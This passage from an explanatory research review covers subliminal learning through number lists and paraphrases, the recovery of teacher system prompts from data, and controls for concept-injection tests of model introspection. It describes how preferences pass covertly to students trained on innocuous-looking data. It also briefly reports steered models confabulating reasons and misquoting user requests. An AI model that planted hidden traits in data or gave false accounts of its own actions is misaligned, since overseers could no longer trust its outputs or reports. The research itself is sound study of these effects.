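A close relative of the original model may be enough to detect traces of steering. Blank and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning. Each version's vectors reduced the loss on the other's text, though less for numbers than for ordinary language. Hu and colleagues cite *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), which found that a preference can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

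### Recovering a system prompt from numbers

Hu and colleagues asked whether a dataset could reveal the exact system prompt behind it. Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any other prompt that someone tries. If the teacher samples from its full distribution at temperature 1, the expected loss on its answers, averaged over questions x, is

L(s) = H(p(y|x,s*)) + D(p(y|x,s*) ‖ p(y|x,s))

The entropy term is the same for every s. It measures the randomness that remains for a reader who knows the prompt. The KL divergence is zero when s is the true prompt and can't be negative, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the model's weights, every other prompt has a strictly higher expected loss.

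The formula also holds when a steering vector replaces the prompt, which is why vector recovery can work. The proof that only one prompt fits best doesn't automatically apply to vectors, because two vectors might produce exactly the same text probabilities.

Even for prompts, the result doesn't show how much text a reader needs. Two prompts may differ so little in their effects that the reader can't tell them apart using a real dataset. The reader also can't try every prompt, so success depends on the search.

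Hu and colleagues' search method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), first optimises 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's words, so that the model predicts the lists as well as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is sometimes generic, so SALVE builds the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of the lists.

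Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on Qwen2.5-7B with four animals and five runs per animal, and compared it with several other methods. The table shows some of the results, averaged across the animals.

| Prompt or method | Loss on new lists | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – |
| The teacher's actual prompt | 0.410 | – |
| OPRO: another language model proposes prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
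| GBDA: gradient search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO: an earlier method that puts optimised vectors into words | 0.449 | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

SALVE's best prompt for the cat lists described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen the recovered prompts, it chose the right animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the actual prompts.

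OPRO's failure also shows how much depends on the reader. It used GPT-5.4-mini, which saw samples of the lists and the losses of the best prompts so far but still wrote generic prompts. Some were about continuing number sequences, and others only said to follow the user's instructions and be concise. In a separate test, the teacher's prompt allowed only the digits 6 and 7, which left an obvious pattern in the numbers, and OPRO described the rule in all five runs.

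### Converting the losses to bits

The loss is 0.516 nats with the default prompt and 0.410 nats with the teacher's actual prompt, a difference of 0.106 nats, or about 0.15 bits. These figures must be per token, because a loss of 0.516 nats for a whole answer would mean that the model typically gives the teacher's exact list a probability of about 60%, which isn't plausible for a list of random-looking numbers. For the four animals separately, the difference ranges from 0.14 to 0.16 bits per token.

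The 0.15 bits is not an exact KL divergence. The teacher sampled each token from at most 20 candidates, with top-p set to 0.8 and a repetition penalty, and Hu and colleagues then removed answers in the wrong format. If the loss comes from the model's ordinary probabilities, it ignores both the sampling settings and the filtering, so it doesn't match the process that produced the lists.

It also concerns a prompt, not a steering vector, but it is large as a rough measure of evidence. For an answer of 40 tokens, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts is about 6 bits, and for 10,000 such answers it is about 61,000 bits. The text information is still at most 1 bit if a fair coin decides between the two prompts. Someone who has the model and both prompts might therefore be able to tell from a single list which prompt the teacher had. The lists look innocuous because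 most readers don't have the model's probabilities, but each list may still contain considerable evidence.

Much of the difference in log-probability may not depend on which animal the teacher prefers. GBDA's prompts were mostly gibberish and never named the animal, but they achieved 60% of the actual prompt's loss reduction. Some contained words such as "loving" and "delight". A prompt about loving any animal might have a similar effect on the numbers. To measure what the lists reveal about the animal, an experimenter would also have to score them under the prompts for the other animals.

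### Weaker results for steered teachers

Hu and colleagues also ran SALVE on lists from steered teachers, using nine animals, three models and steering vectors made with Morgulis and Hewitt's method. Only 22 of the 108 final prompts named the animal. In another 36 runs, a candidate prompt named the animal but the final prompt did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more generic prompt may have fitted the lists better, since no prompt can reproduce everything steering does to a model.

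Even the 22 successes are less convincing than those for prompted teachers. One prompt that counted as naming an eagle is mostly a list of eagles, owls, falcons and hawks, so it would also have counted as a success for an owl vector. Another contains both "dog" and "cat".

SALVE and vector recovery have opposite strengths. SALVE looks for a prompt and works best when the teacher had one. Vector recovery looks for a vector, and it failed on lists from prompted teachers. Someone who doesn't know how the teacher got its preference may need to try both, because either method could miss a trace that the other would find.

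### Why students miss what the lists contain

The lists may contain information about the teacher's preference even if a student doesn't acquire it. Hu and colleagues found that students based on two Llama 3 models barely changed after training on lists from prompted teachers. But SALVE could use the same lists to recover prompts that named the animal.

They then changed how the students learned. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or some emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing. In another, they trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Both changes produced a preference in the Llama students, although the lists, and therefore the information in them, were the same in each case.

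A dispute about training methods also shows how much the results depend on the reader. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step size separately for each weight, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight.

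Blank and colleagues found that students of prompted teachers didn't acquire the preference with SGD or when training changed all the model's weights. Nief and colleagues also found no effect when training all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They did get the effect with SGD, but Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate that result. Morgulis and Hewitt report that lists from their steered teachers passed on the preference both with SGD and when training all the weights, though SGD required a careful search for settings. Feng (2026), in a LessWrong post titled *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, found that the effect can appear regardless of how many weights LoRA adds, as long as the learning rate and amount of data are suitable.

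Some of these differences may come from the data, since steered and prompted teachers write different lists. But the training method can also change the result, even when the lists stay the same. Blank and colleagues trained students on a cat-loving teacher's lists with either Adam or SGD, adjusting the learning rates so that both groups reached a similar loss. Only the students trained with Adam acquired a preference for cats, although those trained with SGD predicted the numbers about as well.

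## Separating a verbal report from incidental traces

Suppose a steered model writes that it detects an injected thought about bread. A reader may already have guessed the concept from baking metaphors earlier in the answer. Text information counts the evidence from the report and the metaphors together. To separate them, the experimenter divides the text into the verbal report, R, and everything else, S, and measures how much R adds for a reader who has already seen S.

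### What the report adds

The chain rule gives the total for any such division (for a given prompt, as before):

I(V;R,S) = I(V;S) + I(V;R|S)

Suppose the experimenter injects either "cats" or "bread" with equal probability. The verbal report names the right concept 75% of the time, and a guess based on the style of the remaining text is also right 75% of the time. Either source alone gives 1 − H(0.75) = 0.189 bits about which concept was injected.

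Suppose also that, for a given concept, the report is equally likely to be right whether the style is right or wrong. The two clues then agree 62.5% of the time, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out, leaving even odds. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.625 × 0.469 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.668 bits, so the two clues together give 0.332 bits. The report adds 0.143 bits to what the style alone gives.

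Now suppose the model rereads its own text and names whichever concept the style suggests. The report is still right 75% of the time, but it gives no new information to a reader who has seen the style. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

Real reports may sometimes work like this. In one example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model steered towards "amphitheaters" first denied detecting an injected thought, then reversed itself and named amphitheaters. The paper says that in such cases the model notices the injection only after it has begun to talk about the concept.

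### Redundancy and the order of the split

The chain rule also works in the other order, as I(V;R) + I(V;S|R). In the first case above, the report contributes 0.189 bits (57% of the total) if it comes first and 0.143 bits (43%) if it comes second. If the report copies the style, whichever part comes first accounts for the whole total.

Order matters because the two parts can give overlapping information (redundancy) and can also give information only when combined (synergy). In the earlier two-word example, the words always match under vector 1 and always differ under vector 2. If one word is the style and the other is the report, neither alone gives any information about the vector, but together they identify it.

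| Case | Style alone | Report alone | Both | Added by report after style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.332 | 0.143 |
| Report copies style | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0 |
| Only the combination matters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposes a way to separate these effects. It divides the information that two sources give about an outcome into a redundant part, a part unique to each source, and a synergistic part, all nonnegative. The redundant part is found by taking the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources give about each possible outcome, then averaging over the outcomes. By this definition, the first case has 0.189 bits of redundant information and 0.143 bits of synergistic information, with none unique to the report or the style.

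The definition gives this result even though the two clues make separate mistakes, because it compares only how much each source reveals about each concept, and here the amounts are equal. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) keeps the same four parts but defines redundancy differently. Giving the chain rule in both orders avoids choosing a definition.

When the report R and the rest of the text S reveal some of the same information, scoring S first is the stricter test of a claim about verbal reports, because it counts only what R adds to S. This is easy to calculate if the model writes its report last. The experimenter scores S under every candidate vector, uses the resulting posterior as the new prior, and then scores R. If the report comes first, finding the probability of S alone requires summing over every report the model could have written, which is practical for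 a single digit but not for a free-form answer.

### Measured effects on ordinary text

Exact scoring picks up every trace in S, even if no one knows what the traces are. An estimate that relies on a particular reader captures only the traces that reader notices. If the reader misses a trace in S that the report then describes, the report will appear to add information that S already contained. Studies of steered text give some idea of what such a reader would need to notice.

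In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models that were summarising conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, and varied the steering strength from −5 to 5. The table gives average scores for news summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each row shows the effect of the vector for that row's property.

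| Property | −2 | −1 | No steering | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading level (lower is simpler) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the sentiment vector clearly changes the average sentiment score, but a single summary reveals little about whether it was steered. The published spread of the scores is about 0.5. If this is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, someone who saw only the sentiment score could tell a steered summary from an unsteered one about 61% of the time.

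Stronger steering leaves other traces. Above a strength of about 2 in either direction, summaries became much worse, though less so with larger models. Models first invented facts that fit the steering direction, such as positive events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words typical of that direction.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, also found that steering strong enough to introduce a concept made text less fluent, partly because of repetition. They measured repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was less reliable because repetitive text is easy to predict. A reader who looks only for improbable text could therefore miss repetition, an obvious sign of steering.

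Macocco and colleagues also measured changes in style by comparing how often steered and unsteered texts use each part of speech, expressing the difference as a KL divergence. Like the average likelihood gap, this divergence measures how far steering moves the text from unsteered text, but not how well a reader could identify the vector.

Braun and colleagues found that steering one property had few effects on others, though they checked only a few. The main exception was that steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three models and used another model to score each answer from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

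About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser. Many vectors therefore leave similar traces, so it may be easier to tell that a vector was on than which one it was. The text probably still contains some evidence of which vector was on, since roughly half of the significant effects were largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern.

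Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so a judge scoring these 67 behaviours would be unlikely to notice a trace of them. Random vectors can still leave traces, as the earlier experiments with number lists show.

### When the vector supplies the words of the report

If I(V;R|S) is positive, something other than the words in S must have carried information about V into the report R. An unsteered copy of the model that reads S and answers the same question can't add information about V beyond what S contains, because its answer depends only on the prompt and S.

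But the vector itself may carry the information. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely wherever it acts, including after "The injected thought is about". This could make the report right 75% of the time, independently of the style, adding the same 0.143 bits as in the example. The model might equally have answered "bread" if asked to name any food. In this case, the report reveals the concept even though the model detected nothing.

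A vector can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, comparing answers to "Did you detect an injected thought?" with answers to factual questions whose correct answer is no. It concludes that this general shift towards "yes" entirely explains the effect on the question about injected thoughts. A "yes" from this model could still carry information about whether a vector was injected, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had detected the injection.

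### Controls and what each removes

No single control removes every alternative explanation. The table lists five, and each leaves at least one route from the vector to the report.

| Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch steering off before the question | The vector's direct effect on the words of the report | Effects through the cache, and clues in earlier text |
| Have the model answer with a number from a shuffled list | A tendency to write the concept's name | A tendency to pick the option that matches the cached concept |
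| Filter out concept words | Explicit mentions | Related words, tone and length |
| Paraphrase the surrounding text | Clues in the exact wording | Clues in the meaning |
| Give the same transcript to an unsteered or different model | Nothing, but it measures what the text alone reveals | Effects of the vector and the cache on the original report |

Switching the vector off before the answer can also remove the effect under study. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) steered most of their models only while the models read the final question. Steering only the prompt had no effect on Gemma 3 27B, even for neutral requests such as "tell me something", so they left the vector on during its answer. Steering the other models during the question was still a weaker control than switching the vector off before the question, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

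The wording of the question matters even after the steering vector is turned off. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", an earlier injection raised the probability of "yes" by 36.2 percentage points without any background document. They acknowledge that a model could answer this from the concept's direct effect on its processing, without recognising that anyone had injected the concept.

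A steering vector can make certain digits more likely, whatever they stand for, so a numbered answer can contain information about the vector even if the model ignores the list of options. To test for this, the experimenter can measure how much the digits reveal about the vector without the list. Reshuffling the options for every trial and counting the chosen concepts instead of the digits averages out most of this effect.

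Filtering out concept words by discarding whole texts can be misleading. In the wedding example, 90% of steered texts and 2% of unsteered ones contain a wedding word. If the experimenter starts with equal numbers of each and discards every text that contains one, only 9% of the remaining texts are steered. The remaining texts can reveal at most 0.45 bits about whether steering was on, compared with 1 bit for the full set. Replacing the words with blanks keeps all the texts, but a blank still shows that there was a wedding word.

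The experimenter also has to filter or paraphrase the earlier text before the model writes its report. Suppose the report copies the style of the earlier text, and the experimenter removes every trace of that style from the earlier text afterwards. The report now appears to add 0.189 bits instead of zero, although neither the report nor the way the model produced it has changed.

A control can also make a concept prominent without steering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections when the only other option was that nothing had happened. The models' reports may therefore have depended on something unusual about the trial, whether or not it involved steering.

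### Traits that survive faithful paraphrase

Whether paraphrasing removes stylistic clues depends on the paraphraser. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal. They had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, several times each, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

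To keep the meaning fixed, they gave instructions to paraphrase faithfully and had a second model score each paraphrase for fidelity. They discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained a word related to the animal. A third model rechecked samples of the accepted dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

Gisler and colleagues compared each student with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no system prompt. The table shows how much more often students of the animal-loving teachers named the teacher's animal as their favourite.

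| Animal | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences showed no significant increase, so frequent mentions of the animal don't explain the result.

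Both teachers rephrased the same sentences, so the difference must come from how they rephrased them. Gisler and colleagues looked for words the animal-loving teachers used more often, but found nothing convincing. "Wave", for example, appeared five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, always in a suitable context. They inspected some paraphrases by hand, including ones the third model had flagged, but no one systematically checked whether the paraphrases were faithful to the originals, so they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning.

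The main lesson for steering experiments is that a steered model shouldn't paraphrase its own text, because it may put the trace back in. Gisler and colleagues didn't test whether a trace survives paraphrasing by a neutral model. A neutral model that sees only the text can't add information about the vector, but it may preserve some of what the text already contains. Their experiment also used a system prompt rather than a steering vector, and measured students' preferences rather than bits.

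Blank and colleagues replicated the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using a teacher model with a preference for tigers, and found that a single steering vector mediated it. The teacher also wrote the paraphrases.

### Giving the transcript to another reader

The most direct way to test whether a report only repeats clues in the text is to show the same transcript to an unsteered copy of the model and ask the same question. If the copy names the concept as often as the steered model did, the clues are enough to explain the steered model's accuracy. The steered model may still have had another source of information, so comparing answers trial by trial is more informative than comparing success rates.

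An unsteered copy is usually a better control than a different model, which may miss clues specific to the original, as the experiments with number lists showed.

This control also catches an error in classifier-based estimates. Suppose the classifier can't find the concept in S but can easily read the word "bread" in the report, so the report seems to add information. If an unsteered copy's answer seems to add just as much, the classifier has missed something in S, because the copy's answer actually adds nothing.

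Lederman and Mahowald ran a simple version of the test by putting the name of a concept in the model's first reply. Without steering, neither of their models ever claimed to detect an injection, even though the out-of-place word was visible. With steering, the word raised Qwen's detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points, and at every layer it raised the rate of naming the right concept by more than it raised the detection rate. Clues in the transcript may therefore explain more of a model's success at naming a concept than at detecting an injection.

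## What information in the text shows about introspection

Researchers often use concept injection to test whether a language model can introspect, meaning that it can notice and report its own internal states. The argument that it can has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The experimenter chose the vector at random.
2. The model's report contains information about the vector.
3. That information did not reach the report through text the model had already written.
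4. Therefore, the model registered its own internal state.

Measuring the information in the text can test the premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A steering vector can change a model's report without the model detecting anything, just as it can make the model mention weddings.

### Anthropic's injection experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey ran the experiment that most later studies copy or dispute. He told nine Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on half of the trials. After the model's prewritten reply, "Ok.", he asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

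Lindsey tried 50 concepts at several layers and four strengths, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim a detection and name the right concept, and it could not name the concept before claiming the detection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

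Suppose a fair coin decides whether to inject, and the model says "yes" in exactly 20% of injected trials and never in the others. The presence information in its answer is then

H(0.10) − ½ H(0.20) = 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.11 bits

A "yes" proves that there was an injection, but the model says it in only a tenth of all trials. After a "no", the probability of an injection is still 44%.

The true figure could be lower. The 100 control trials can't rule out a false-positive rate of 3%, which would reduce the information to 0.06 bits. Lindsey also ran only 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and picking the best combination tends to overstate the true rate. But Opus 4.1 detected a similar share of injections, 18% in 50 trials, when he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. That prompt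 let the model mention the injected concept without claiming a detection.

As with Llama 3.1 405B, most of the information comes from naming the concept. If the 50 concepts are equally likely and every failed trial produces the same "no", the correct names add 0.56 bits, for a total of 0.67 bits. But steering can produce the names by itself more easily than it can produce the rest of the report.

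### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The table shows what each one requires of the information in a report.

| Criterion | Meaning | Condition on information |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the internal state correctly | The report gives information about the vector, and what it claims is true |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different report | The report gives information about a randomly chosen vector |
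| Internality | The state's influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output | The report adds information to the earlier text |
| Metacognitive representation | The model internally represents the fact that it is in this state, rather than just putting the state into words | None |

A report can be informative without being accurate. In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector before the prewritten word, they more often claimed to have meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. The answer therefore gives information about the model's earlier activations, even when the model falsely claims to have chosen the word.

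*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a similar effect in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An injection into the developing chain of thought made the model write a coherent haiku on the wrong topic, then misquote the user's request to match. A reader could easily identify the injected topic from the haiku, even though the model's account of the request is wrong.

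Random assignment shows that the vector caused the difference between reports, but a report is grounded only if it depends on the particular state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term "causal bypassing" for an intervention that produces an accurate report without going through that state. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection question the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected.

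For a yes-or-no answer, internality is the easiest criterion to check. If the first word of the answer is "yes", the model wrote nothing between the start of the injection and that word, so the information in it can't have come through the model's own text. For longer answers, the chain rule separates the information the report adds from the information already in the earlier text.

Metacognitive representation has no corresponding condition because two models could assign the same probability to every text under every vector, even if only one represents its own state. Any quantity calculated from those probabilities, including text information, would be the same for both. *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post by Sridharan, gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading is accurate and depends on the state of its sensor even though the thermometer isn't aware of anything. If a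 thermometer reliably distinguishes 16 equally likely temperatures, its reading gives 4 bits, far more than Claude's 0.11.

Lindsey acknowledges that he doesn't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. He argues indirectly that injecting a "bread" vector should make the model say "bread", not "yes", so to answer "yes" the model must first have registered that something is unusual. The argument fails if injection makes "yes" more likely for some simpler reason.

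### A general shift towards uncertainty

Sridharan looked for a simpler reason in 14 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo). He injected 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths, and told each model to answer only "yes" or "no". Some questions were about injected thoughts, and others were factual questions to which the answer was obviously "no", such as "Is the Earth flat?" For each question, he measured how much the injection changed the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no".

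If a model notices injections, "yes" should gain more on the question about injected thoughts than on the factual ones. The difference averaged 0.013 logits but varied widely between models, from 4.14 for a small Qwen model and 3.27 for a small Llama to −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. The post gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.16 for the average. That is too narrow for a claim about models in general, because with scores this far apart, an interval based on 14 models would extend at least one logit in each direction.

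Sridharan found that the size of the shift depended on how confident the model was before the injection. Its answers moved furthest towards "yes" on questions where it would normally give a very confident "no". He suggests that injection makes the model less certain of either answer, which shrinks the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits.

A shift like this can look like detection. The table shows a made-up example in which injection halves every gap.

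| Question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | 1.8% | 11.9% | +2 |
| Is the Earth flat? | 0.005% | 0.7% | +5 |
| Was this a control trial? | 98.2% | 88.1% | −2 |
| Is the Earth round? | 99.995% | 99.3% | −5 |

Here the injection shifts the factual answers further in logits than the answer to the detection question, but the factual answers start so far from 50% that their probabilities barely change. The model therefore appears to notice the injection, whichever way the experimenter asks about it. Its answer to the detection question gives 0.03 bits of presence information. Lindsey's control could miss the same kind of shift. He injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in affirmative answers, but he counted answers and didn't compare logits.

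Inverting the questions, as in the last two rows, helps distinguish a shrinking gap from a general bias towards "yes", which would make "yes" more likely for both the original and inverted questions. Sridharan's results were mixed. In Qwen-235B, injection moved the answers to both the inverted detection question and the inverted factual questions towards "no", as a shrinking gap predicts. In Qwen-14B, the factual answers moved towards "no", but the model became much more likely to say that the trial was a control. Mistral-123B moved in the opposite direction from Qwen-14B on both kinds of question, and Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both. The shrinking was clearer when he plotted individual questions by their original gap, because large gaps in either direction tended to shrink.

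Sridharan explains the naming of the concept separately, as "concept leakage", in which the active vector leads the model to name the vector's concept once the model has claimed a detection. One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* pointed out in a comment on the post that this explanation requires the vector to stay on during the answer. It can't explain the nine-concept results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who switched the vector off before asking, although the cache may still have made the matching option more likely.

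### What a shrinking gap can't explain

If injection only shrinks the gap between "yes" and "no", it can raise the probability of "yes" to 50% but no higher. Macar and colleagues found a much higher rate for some concepts in Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in 97% of trials with "trees" and in none of the control trials. For some other concepts, such as "monuments", the detection rate was zero.

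Greedy decoding is another problem for this explanation. Shrinking all the gaps by the same factor keeps the most likely word in first place, so it can't change a greedy answer. But Lindsey generated his published examples at temperature 0, and in several of them Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that it denied without the injection. In at least some cases, then, the injection did more than make the model less certain, though the examples don't show how often this happens because Lindsey chose their concepts and strengths.

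Lederman and Mahowald also found evidence against a universal shift towards uncertainty. They used the logit lens to track "yes" and "no" through the layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B during factual questions whose answer is no. At most layers, steering left the ratio of "yes" to "no" unchanged or lowered it. On the question about injected thoughts, steering greatly raised the ratio. Their results and Sridharan's could both be correct, because the logit lens readings come mostly from intermediate layers, while Sridharan measured the final logits.

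Their other controls are less favourable to introspection. They kept the wording of the experiment but asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always answered no without steering, but answered yes in 16.3% of coherent trials with a strong injection at layer 30. If each trial has a 50% chance of an injection, the answer about Trump gives 0.09 bits of information about whether Qwen itself received one, nearly as much as the 0.11 bits from Claude's answer about its own thoughts. In 29% of trials with the same injection, Qwen also claimed to feel that it had hands.

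Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models detect injections, because at the layers they focused on, the rates for the absurd questions never reached those for the question about injected thoughts. At many other layers, a steered model was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim it had received one itself. Its answers about the other model, which it knew nothing about, gave information about its own activations.

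A single direction in activation space that promotes "yes" could also imitate detection. Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one concept vector from another and injecting the difference and, separately, its reverse. If one injection pushed the model towards "yes" along such a direction, the other should push it towards "no". But both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it usually missed. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but the model might still be responding to a loss of confidence that occurs whichever way the activations move.

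Macar and colleagues then traced the effect to particular features in the model. Features they call "gates" promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no steering. Injecting a concept activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to output "yes". Resetting the most important gates to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The circuit explains how an injection leads to a "yes", but it doesn't settle whether the model represents its own state. If the gates also promote "no" on factual questions, suppressing them might produce the kind of shift that Sridharan measured.

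Training also affects detection. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, produced claims of detection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones, so the claims gave almost no information about whether anything had been injected. In OLMo models published at different stages of training, false positives fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

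### Noticing something without knowing what

A model might detect that its activations are unusual without identifying the concept responsible. Lederman and Mahowald call such detection "content-agnostic". Their main evidence is that wrong guesses are mostly unrelated to the injected concept. Qwen usually guesses "apple", and even when those guesses are excluded, the rest tend to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) theory that people often notice something about their own minds and then make up an explanation.

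Sridharan found a similar result by naming a concept in the question. For example, he asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans while injecting either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". A model that could identify the injected concept would say "yes" more often when it matched the one in the question. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models.

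Sridharan takes this as evidence against metacognitive representation. But a model can meet Lindsey's definition by registering only some property of the injected thought, such as that it was unusual in context, and such a model would also fail the test. Naming oceans in the question may make the "oceans" vector less unusual, which could hide some sensitivity to the concept.

Detection and naming also differ inside the model. Macar and colleagues prewrote the start of the answer, up to "The thought is about", and let the model supply the concept. When they reset the gate features, correct naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection. Detection was best with injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as injections moved towards the later layers.

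Content-agnostic detection can still give information about the concept, because some vectors are easier to detect than others. Macar and colleagues divided 500 concepts into two groups. The model detected those in one group 66.1% of the time and those in the other 8.8% of the time. If an experimenter injects one of the 500 at random, the model's "yes" or "no" alone gives about 0.28 bits of information about which group the concept came from. The real figure is probably slightly lower, because Macar and colleagues used the detection rates to form the groups. A reader who knows the rates can use this information even if the model cannot identify the concept.

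Models may also have some access to the strength of an injection. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B sorted injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. By Fano's inequality, answers with 70% accuracy carry at least 0.64 of the possible 2 bits of information about strength. The same model did badly at choosing the injected concept from a list. Stronger vectors disrupt a model more, so it could judge strength from the amount of disruption without recognising an injected thought. Its answers would carry the same number of bits whether or not it recognised one.

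### An injection or just an unusual state

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "a researcher injected a vector" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A report therefore gives the same amount of information about both, so no calculation on the experiment's results can show which of them the model is reporting.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues used their trials with the "obsessed" prompt and no injection. They offered the models three answers: a change to the text, a change to the model's "thoughts", or no change. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and tended to choose the change to its thoughts. Qwen3 32B usually chose no change. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result when given two options but failed when given three.

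Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. This is a serious problem for using such reports to identify injections. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because a model could correctly detect an unusual preoccupation without identifying its cause. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also that a model could pass the three-way test without introspecting, by recognising some superficial sign of steering.

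Lindsey found some evidence that models can separate injected concepts from text. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but all the models got both right more often than chance, so the injection hadn't simply replaced the sentence. But a vector that makes the model more likely to mention its concept could produce the "thought" directly, and Lindsey notes that the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

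### Comparing the model with an outside reader

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A system introspects if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation and no special knowledge of the situation. A model that works out its own state by rereading its answers does not introspect by this definition if another reader could do the same.

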